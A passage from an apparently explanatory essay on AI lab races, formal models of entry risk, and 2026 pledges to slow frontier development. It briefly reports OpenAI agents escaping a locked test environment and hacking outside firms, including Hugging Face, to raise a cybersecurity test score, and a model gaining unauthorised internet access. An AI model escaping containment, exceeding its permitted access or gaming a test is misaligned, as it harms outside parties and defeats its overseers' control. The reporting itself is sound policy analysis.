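Ellen does not estimate how much Anthropic's founding sped up the race, though he ranks it alongside the scaling of GPT as something no later safety work could make up for. Karnofsky thinks that abstaining would slow progress only slightly, and the timeline of the early years supports this. Anthropic sold nothing until after ChatGPT, and Google and Meta had comparable models at about the same time, so by 2023 Anthropic's founding can hardly have sped up the industry by more than a few months. It is harder to put an upper limit on its effect since then, because OpenAI now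 has to respond to what Anthropic does. Its founders' earlier work on GPT-3 probably mattered more than the company did at first, but that work belongs to the account of OpenAI.

xAI probably hastened matters least. It arrived when the boom had already begun, and by Musk's own account it has won little of the market. It bought a great many chips and hired researchers from other labs, which raised everyone's costs and may even have slowed some rivals a little.

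The charge concerns coordination as well as speed. A participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* argued that OpenAI had created a second world-leading lab, and that two labs are much harder to coordinate than one. The participant added that OpenAI had encouraged a belief that researchers should publish everything, which would make it harder for a lab to be cautious near the end, but accepted that more labs would probably have appeared anyway. Others doubted that there had been much cooperation to lose. One pointed out that humanity had only partly managed to cooperate on nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, and that AI was cheaper to build and changed faster.

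### The labs' reply: release early and gradually

The labs claim that AGI was coming anyway, but OpenAI has also argued that moving early is good for safety. In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one. He argued that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems gives people, governments and institutions time to see what AI can do, adapt the economy and write rules while mistakes do less harm. He also argued that it avoids having only one chance to get things right.

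Some of this has happened. Few legislators had thought about language models before ChatGPT, and within a year governments were holding summits on AI safety and asking labs to publish policies. Researchers outside the labs could examine systems that would otherwise have stayed inside Google. If Google had improved its models in private for several more years, the public might have met a much stronger system with no preparation.

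Alexander replied that the argument does not justify how fast OpenAI moved. Someone who wanted society to adapt would release one system, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and released GPT-4 in March. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them. In his view, OpenAI was gradual only in that it did not do years of research in secret and then release everything at once.

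His objection has become stronger since. In 2026, Second Thoughts called the pace of change "insane" and said the whole industry felt it was in a race. AP reported that Musk, who is not a reliable forecaster, told the Oakland jury that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. Early release gave the world several years' warning, but the labs used much of that time to build the next models faster, and competition gives each of them a reason not to wait for society to catch up.

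### The labs' reply: use the computing power before it piles up

The other reply concerns what researchers call a compute overhang. If researchers take another ten years to learn how to build AGI, and chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful in the meantime, there will already be enough computing power to run it on a huge scale. AI could then go from weak to overwhelming very quickly. If labs instead use the available computing power as they go, they can advance only as fast as they can buy more, which is slow, expensive and easy to notice.

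This is why Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought it would be safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. He also expected short timelines to make coordination easier. A participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* applied the same reasoning to GPT-3, arguing that if DeepMind had discovered the power of large language models first, it could have gone from that discovery to AGI in less time because it had far more resources than OpenAI.

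Paul Christiano, who led safety research at OpenAI in its early years, was the argument's most respectable supporter. He thought the effect was real, and guessed that it had done more good than all the extra safety work that slower AI progress would have allowed. He had worked on the technology himself, so he had some reason to hope this was true, but he has also said that a lasting worldwide pause would reduce the risk further.

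The argument's obvious weakness is that demand for computing power increases the supply. When labs buy chips, Nvidia earns more and builds more, so more chips exist later than otherwise would have. Altman's own plans made the problem worse, since in 2024 he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip production. If a chip shortage keeps AI's progress gradual, a company that relies on the shortage for safety should not be trying to end it.

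By 2026 the overhang argument has lost most of its force. It was strongest between about 2017 and 2020, when a single lab could multiply the computing power behind its models many times over just by spending more. That slack was the overhang, and OpenAI used much of it for GPT-3. Labs now buy computing power years in advance, and Second Thoughts calls the change a move from overhang to "crunch". Whatever the earlier speed achieved, a lab that already uses all the chips it can get cannot claim that it must go faster to use up idle ones.

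Alexander also reconstructed a version of the reply that depends on the careful labs being ahead. In this version, their lead lets them slow down once without losing control of the pace. A pause is more useful near the end, when researchers can study truly dangerous systems, than while they can study only chatbots. The careful labs should therefore go at full speed now and use their lead to slow down later.

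This works only if the labs gain and keep a lead, the last years are much more valuable for safety work than the earlier ones, and the labs slow down when the time comes. Alexander doubted all three. Safety researchers told him they already had more than enough to do with existing systems. One said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

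The evidence has gone against the labs' argument that a lead would give them time for safety work. Anthropic has cited its rivals' speed as a reason for promising less. Dubach suggests comparing how fast new capabilities and safety practices spread between labs, and judged that capabilities were spreading faster as of May 2026. A lab whose lead disappears within months has very little time for safety work at the end of the race, and its rivals have been told in advance that it may not stop.

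## Formal models of when a safer entrant reduces risk

A new lab can lower the risk of catastrophe by reaching AGI before a more dangerous rival does, but it can also raise the risk by making every lab hurry. Founders have mostly argued about the first effect, and their critics about the second. Simple arithmetic shows how the two trade off.

### A worked example

Suppose one lab is on its way to building AGI that would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe. A more careful lab's AGI would carry a 10% chance. If the more careful lab entered, it would have a 30% chance of building AGI first. These numbers are illustrative.

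If entry changed nothing else, the total risk would be 70% of 20% plus 30% of 10%, which is 17%. But competition makes both labs hurry, which adds d percentage points to the risk whichever lab wins. The total is then 17% + d, so the new lab reduces risk only if d is under 3 points.

In general, entry reduces risk when q × (r − e) is greater than d, where q is the entrant's chance of being first, r is the rival's risk, e is the entrant's own risk and d is the risk added by haste. Founders talk mostly about r − e, how much more careful they are than the rival. But if a lab is 10 percentage points safer and has only a 10% chance of being first, its entry reduces risk only if haste adds less than one percentage point. The lab can improve its chance by going faster, but that also increases d.

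Now suppose a second careful lab enters, also with a 10% risk and a 30% chance of being first, which it takes from the existing labs in proportion to their own chances. The average risk among those labs is 17% instead of 20%, because one of them is already careful. Ignoring any risk added by haste, the second lab lowers the total to 14.9%, a reduction of 2.1 points. A third such lab would lower it by about 1.5 points. Each careful lab leaves less risk for the next one to remove, but the risk each adds through haste need not shrink at the same rate.

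If the entrant is wrong about being safer and carries the same 20% risk as its rival, its entry only adds the risk from haste, d, which brings the total to 20% + d.

The example leaves out any influence the first entrant has on its rival's safety, an effect Anthropic calls the race to the top. If the entrant's conduct led its rival to cut its risk from 20% to 18%, the total would fall by another 1.4 percentage points. An entrant could then justify moving faster, provided its rivals did become safer.

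### The unilateralist's curse

The example treats the entrant's 10% as a fact, but founders have to estimate it, and the people who start labs are not a random sample of those who could have. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several people who all want the common good can each take an action that would affect everyone, and each judges separately whether it would serve that good. Some will overrate the action and others underrate it, but only one person needs to act, so the outcome depends on whoever rates it highest. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

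In their model, nobody is selfish or biased, and each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If a harmful action looks good to any one person with probability p, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the harm is as large as the typical error, one person deciding alone takes the action about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%, and with ten it is over 80%.

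One of their historical examples closely resembles the founding argument. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

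Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of an action does not depend on who takes it. Founders claim that AGI would be safer in their hands, so applying the unilateralist's curse to them extends the argument. It still seems to hold in a weaker form. If fifty capable people each estimate how careful their lab would be, those with the highest estimates are the most likely to start one. Some of them are more careful and others have overrated themselves, and they cannot easily tell which group they are in. If half of the entrant's 10-point advantage in the worked example is this kind of error, its true risk is 15%, and the added risk from haste that would cancel the benefit of its entry falls from 3 points to 1.5.

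The same selection effect applies to the other quantities. People are more likely to start a lab if they overrate its chance of winning, exaggerate the rival's danger or underrate the harm from haste. These errors do not cancel out, because each makes founding a lab look better. Money and control, which Brockman and Sutskever admitted had influenced them in 2017, also push people toward founding one.

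People who know about the curse can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their reasoning, require a higher expected benefit before acting, or ask whether a majority of those able to act would approve. But such a vote can be skewed, since it excludes people who are unable to act only because they thought the action was a bad idea and never prepared for it. A vote among the heads of frontier labs, for example, would leave out researchers who had declined to start one.

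The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that thoughtful people largely escape the unilateralist's curse. A person's choice matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others have probably seen something wrong with the idea. A rational person takes this into account before acting. In one example, 15 people each form an impression that is right 75% of the time, and each person who thinks the action is good goes ahead with a probability of only about 15%. They still make mistakes, and a majority vote would do much better.

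This defence works less well for AI labs. Others' restraint could not warn the founders, but they could see that others were acting. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each concluded that they were the right people to build AGI, and anyone who knows this has a reason to be less sure of the same conclusion about themselves.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession in the original paper on the curse that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. The original paper responds that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good. Neither response settles the matter for AI, but the historical average is a poor guide because a single disaster could outweigh many successes.

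### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI was founded, models a race between several teams to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level set by chance and chooses a safety level from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the safety level it chose.

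How widely skill varies compared with safety also matters, because a team gains little by cutting corners when skill varies a lot. Enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success, matters too. It ranges from zero, where a team does not care who builds a safe AI, to one, where a rival's safe AI is as bad for it as a disaster.

When a team cuts its safety slightly, it becomes more likely to win, but it also adds danger in the cases where it would have won anyway. With more teams, each is less likely to have won anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the safety level they settle on is the range of skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. When skill varies as much as safety and enmity is at its highest, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving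 the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

In this model, the founding argument does most harm by increasing enmity. A founder who fears that a rival would use AGI to become a dictator, as Musk and Sutskever feared, will consider the rival's safe AGI nearly as bad as a disaster. The fear may be justified, but it makes a lab more willing to take risks to win. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, which is close to what OpenAI promised in its stop-and-assist clause and the opposite of starting another lab.

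They also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's skill. If every team's skill is known, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can while still discouraging the runner-up, which is very few when the runner-up is close behind. They thought that AI research in 2013 was near the case in which nobody knew anyone's skill. Labs now publish test scores for each new model and follow one another within months, which is much closer to the case in which every team's skill is known.

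Adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With enmity at one half and skill varying five times as much as safety, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only teams with little skill take risks in this case, and a larger field is less likely to have an unskilled winner. An entrant can therefore help by being more skilled than the others, because it can win without taking risks.

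However, the model cannot test the founders' main claim, because its teams differ only in skill. All of them would make the same trade between safety and winning in the same position, so no team has better values than the others. The model also leaves out how long the race takes, so a new team can make the others less careful but cannot make AI arrive sooner and leave less time for safety research.

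### Benevolent preemption

Time for safety research is central to Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper by a finance scholar who revised it in May 2026. Two players compete to deploy AGI, and the longer they wait, the more likely it is to be safe. Tan takes the case in which the winner gets everything. If V is the value of a safe AGI, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, I the cost of deployment and π the probability that the AGI is safe, the payoffs are:

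- for the player who deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other player: −(1 − π)D

A catastrophe harms both players equally, so it doesn't affect a player's choice between going first and coming second. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deployment is worth its risks only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", in which a player deploys AGI despite expecting a net loss.

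Suppose that AGI is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each player 100. Each player will race for any prize worth more than 12.5, although deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. If a catastrophe costs 200, players still race for any prize worth more than 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile only above 62.5. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter racing, but it widens the range of prizes for which players race even though deployment isn't worthwhile.

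Tan then supposes that one player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. He calls acting on this belief benevolent preemption, or the "saviour's trap". Going first gains an extra benefit, the "saviour premium", equal to the harm from a catastrophe, D, times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. With the risks from the worked example, the entrant's AGI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%. If D is 100, the premium is 10, which covers the cost of deployment, so the entrant would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. The worse the entrant thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to go first, so a minor AI disaster that frightened everyone could speed up the race.

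This is the founding argument in algebraic form, and it helps explain why people who fear AGI most are among the keenest to build it. Tan names Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples, but gives no source for a phrase he attributes to Amodei. Musk's remarks at xAI's launch fit this pattern reasonably well.

Acting on the premium by going first lowers the risk if a player really is safer and its rival is about to deploy. But when both players think they are the safer one, both cut short their safety research, even though at most one can be right. Tan presents the premium as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but they differ. Because of the curse, the people who act tend to have overrated themselves, whereas the premium gives anyone who rates themselves highly a reason to hurry, whether or not they are right.

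Tan's result also depends on assuming that if one player waits, its rival deploys anyway, so the player who waits still faces the risk of catastrophe. If both could hold back, a player who waited might avoid the catastrophe altogether, and the loss from it would no longer cancel out. So Tan assumes, as the founders did, that AGI is coming regardless, and the race follows from that assumption.

Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research institute. In that paper's model, players choose before the race has begun, and cooperation can last if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first. OpenAI's founders were arguably closer to that situation in 2015 than to the one Tan models, since nobody was near deploying AGI.

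Tan's remedies would change what the players stand to gain or lose. If the loser were sure of half the prize, nobody would have a reason to go first. Tan also suggests making developers post a deposit, which they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate. Tan accepts that the ideal deposit, twice the cost of global ruin, is more than anyone could pay, but thinks a smaller one would still help.

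### How risk changes as labs are added

Neither model gives a figure for how much a new lab makes labs hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does, but the figure rests on assumed numbers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Going more slowly gives safety research more time to build up. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but only one lab wins the commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

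Labs race because each considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates, and because each hopes to win the prize from the others. In Gan's model, a lab racing against two others will accept a month's delay only if it cuts cumulative hazard, the sum of the risk in each month, by at least 0.083. If all three labs decided together, they would accept the delay for a cut of 0.0025, about one thirty-third as much. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize.

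Gan takes his starting point from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three labs go through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. He then changes the number of labs:

| Labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
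| Four or five | 95%, the most the model allows | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

For the first three rows, Gan assumes that the danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs, so the whole increase comes from labs moving faster. The third lab adds 22 points, far above the 3-point limit for the careful entrant in the worked example. Even a third lab that was perfectly safe at any speed would barely reduce the risk if it had a 30% chance of being first. The risk would be 70% of 75%, or 52.5%, compared with 53% without it. This comparison is rough because in Gan's model the danger comes from every lab, including those that lose.

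The fourth lab adds only about 6 points, because the others are already close to full speed. By the same rough arithmetic, it would reduce total risk if its own risk were below about 60% and its rivals' were 81%. On these assumptions, founding a lab does the most harm by making labs hurry when there are few others, so the case against OpenAI is stronger than the case against xAI. Gan also modeled each new lab as bringing its own danger. Risk then rose with every lab he added, up to five, even though each lab sometimes slowed down.

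When one lab in the model almost stops its capability research, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on it from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. The rivals slow down out of self-interest, because they face less competition for the prize. Karnofsky expected no such slowdown if Anthropic stopped, but he assumed that rivals would take over its talent and investment. In Gan's model, each lab keeps the same computing power whatever happens to the others. If the prize were smaller, the rivals could speed up in response to a small slowdown by one lab.

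Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none would gain by rushing, because none could get ahead. All the labs would also share the danger from any one lab's research, and each would have a reason to go as slowly as a common rule would require. OpenAI's founders gave a different argument for openness.

But the result requires complete and immediate publication. If labs publish late or keep some research to themselves, they still have a lead to compete for, as they did when OpenAI published the scaling laws. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings without sharing their own, and the careless outsider Scott Alexander worried about in 2015.

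Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, in which leading AI companies promised safety controls and audits, to have no effect on the race. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI, so each lab still gains as much by speeding up. The audits could still make AI safer. If they led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the labs would also put more into capability research, offsetting part of the benefit. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

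The main weakness of these results is that Gan chose many of the inputs. He did not observe how strongly labs respond to competition, but assumed that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research and worked out how strong the contest had to be to produce that split. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no contest produces it, because the labs would want to go even faster without one. The labs are also identical, so Gan, like Armstrong and colleagues, cannot show what a more careful lab would change. A common rule that stretched 18 months into almost six years would be very hard to enforce, and he leaves out what the public would lose by waiting.

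### What decides the answer

Whether a safer entrant reduces risk depends mostly on how much safer it is than its rivals, how likely it is to be first, how much haste it causes, and how much it improves its rivals' behaviour. None of the models measures any of these quantities. Gan describes his numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. Even the overall risk is very uncertain. He cites judgements of 75% for a rapid transition with almost no safety effort and 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, while surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. These figures do not all describe the same event, but the spread is many times larger than the 3 percentage points in the worked example.

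Haste is perhaps the easiest to estimate, because outsiders can see when labs release their models. To compare it with the benefit of a safer lab, one also has to know how much risk each month of haste adds. Gan's figures imply about 2 percentage points if the risk at full speed is 75%, and a little over 1 point if it is 25%. Six to ten weeks of extra haste would then cancel the safer lab's 3-point benefit.

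Those weeks would have to be lost from the final period in Gan's model, when AI is already doing much of the research. Releasing ChatGPT earlier shortens that period mainly by attracting more labs that will still be competing when the period begins.

The difference in safety between two labs is much harder to estimate. Outsiders can compare published policies and test results, but nobody has seen how any lab behaves when it is close to AGI and a rival is just behind. Founders have to judge the difference before their lab exists, when the unilateralist's curse gives the most reason to doubt their judgment.

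## The labs' calls for a joint slowdown and the founding argument (2026)

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. By September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that the industry should slow down. OpenAI's founders had founded it believing that nobody could stop AI, and Musk had started xAI because he thought a pause was unrealistic.

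### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards for stronger models. The company wrote that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards were not ready, a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause requirement. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* called it the policy's most significant update to date.

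Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) blamed a collective action problem, much like the prisoner's dilemma Amodei described in 2024. The old policy had tried to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argued that the combined risk from all developers mattered instead. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited a lack of effective regulation.

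Anthropic now justified not leaving the race, even temporarily, with the same reasoning Altman had used in 2015 to justify entering it. The premise that others will build AI anyway is clearest in a footnote on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds relatively little danger given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

Anthropic kept three commitments that depend on its competitors:

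- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good.
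- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so the first commitment will seldom apply. The second does not apply if even one competitor cannot show that its model is safe. The policy therefore requires least of Anthropic when the race is closest. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, as OpenAI does under its stop-and-assist clause.

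Version 3.0 did add public disclosure requirements that did not apply to the founding arguments of 2015 and 2021. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals, it must publish a comparison with them, explain what the world gains from its staying at the frontier, and list what it has done to bring about regulation. When that reasoning plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

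Critics were mostly angry about the broken promise. An Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have come to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A LessWrong commenter replied that when he complained that Anthropic was pushing AI capabilities forward, employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

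Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now considered all the labs' safety commitments worthless, and that others asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. The second objection is stronger than the complaint about bad faith. A conditional promise makes sense if pausing alone would hand the lead to careless developers, but Anthropic had hoped that rivals would copy its restraint. After February, a rival that wanted to loosen its own rules could cite Anthropic's reasons.

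### From safety tests to a slower pace

Anthropic would no longer promise to pause alone, but on 4 June it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It had disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code, and it warned that AI might be nearing the ability to build its own successors. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blogger recalls dismissing the call as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse.

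Later that month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models more like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. Amodei did not ask anyone to develop AI more slowly. He wanted democracies to share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, because he thought a country three years behind in AI might fare like medieval swordsmen against Second World War Marines. He thought AI might soon resemble weaponisable nuclear material and need stricter rules, but he did not want to write those rules before the evidence supported them.

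The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), went further on speed. In the letter, published in July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for a slowdown to begin. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Schulman and Zaremba, two of OpenAI's early researchers, also signed. Altman was not among the most prominent signatories, but Axios reported that he had told reporters OpenAI helped shape the wording.

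The letter changed the founding premise from "nobody can stop AI" to "no company can slow it alone". A law or an agreement between companies could solve the second problem but not the first. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, described the problem as a matter of choice, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The letter gained force on 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents had been trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

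### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that he feared a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

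He proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch a lab but does not slow it down. The other two steps depended on agreement from other companies and governments.

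Amodei did not regard stopping unilaterally as a serious option. He wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He called for pacing, which meant taking enough time to make models safe without halting training. One attraction of doing this together was that labs could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", so his own company would lose little.

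Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. The models then could not deceive people or act coherently for long, he wrote, so researchers would have learned little from studying them during a pause. Now, he argued, the models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His account of 2023 is open to dispute, because safety researchers told Scott Alexander that year that they already had more than enough to do. It is also in tension with Anthropic's early case for building large models, which was that they were already useful for safety research.

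The other founders answered within two days:

- Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised the same access for evaluators. He added that labs did not have to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*
- Musk wrote "Dario is right". He also repeated his idea that competitors should review one another's models before release, as reported in Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.
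- Hassabis called the essay a pointer to the "right path forward". In July he had proposed a standards body that would test frontier models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, and that companies calling for restraint were still raising large sums to build stronger models. Hassabis's position had changed least. He had once favoured a single leading project, and in a field with several leaders, the nearest substitute is a standards body with the power to slow everyone down.

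Some critics thought the call served Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that only rich, established companies could bear the new rules. Whatever Amodei's motives, the charge is hard to dismiss. Each founder since 2010 had justified entering the field by saying the existing builders were not good enough, and strict rules could stop the next person who thinks so from entering.

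### The pauses that labs made alone

Between February and November, OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back without waiting for the others.

| Lab and date | What it held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February–June | Release of its Claude Mythos model | About four months | The model's ability to find and exploit security flaws |
| OpenAI, August | Training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model | Just over two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face |
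| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | No end date given in its November essay | An internal model gained unauthorised internet access |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | To improve security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Misuse |

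Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes the incident that led to the September pause. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed its own failures, so they are closer to repairs than to voluntary restraint.

Anthropic's November delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, is a better example because the company said no incident had prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to security and safety work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company found and fixed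 over 18,000 security issues. Smaller-scale research continued, which made up for some of the lost time.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". That is reasonable if METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is right about how much AI is speeding up research. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so six weeks may now equal almost three months at the old pace. But outsiders cannot check the delay. The blog Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, or will see when pretraining starts. The blogger accepted that the company had delayed something, because it had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

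The evidence that rivals moved ahead is thin. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI said its September pause had done it real competitive harm, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile source, counted four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, during Anthropic's own delay, the last of which Google ranked first on an index of coding agents. Google must have trained most or all of these before it could have known about the delay, so they are evidence that a rival was moving quickly but not that it exploited the delay.

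Anthropic also kept selling its models. It released two new ones on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by 7% to 8% on the morning it announced the delay, though index funds had to buy them that day regardless of the announcement.

These pauses do not support the claim that restraint only helps competitors. Both labs say they lost ground, though both have an interest in advertising a sacrifice. Anthropic also gained security fixes and staff for safety work, and neither lab dropped out of the race. Anthropic's managers evidently thought pausing alone for six weeks was worthwhile, although their policy warned that a lone pause could make the world less safe. The pauses are much weaker evidence about the effects of a long pause. Six weeks is too short for a rival to train a new model in response, and a lab that stopped for a year might well lose its customers,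 investors and staff, as Karnofsky predicted.

The pauses did not lead the labs to compete at slowing down either. OpenAI copied Anthropic's offer to evaluators within a day, but no account of Anthropic's pretraining delay mentions a rival matching it. Rivals seem to copy restraint readily when it requires little sacrifice.

### Whether the rivals can agree

Governments rejected a slowdown almost as quickly as the labs welcomed one. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours of Amodei's essay, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* His reason, "whoever wins AI wins", was a version of the founding argument. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants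 calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China saw it as a "Cold War tactic".

Both governments then agreed to something smaller. Late in September the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and American labs signed an accord on safety controls and audits. Neither limits the speed of AI development, but they show that rivals can agree to exchange information and allow inspections. Labs have still fallen short on inspection. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators in but had not given them all the access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

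A limit on speed is much harder to verify. Amodei had offered the Soviet-American arms talks of the 1970s as a model. The New Indian Express columnist objected that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where others could not reliably detect them.

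The same columnist summarised a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that sorts a two-country race into four cases:

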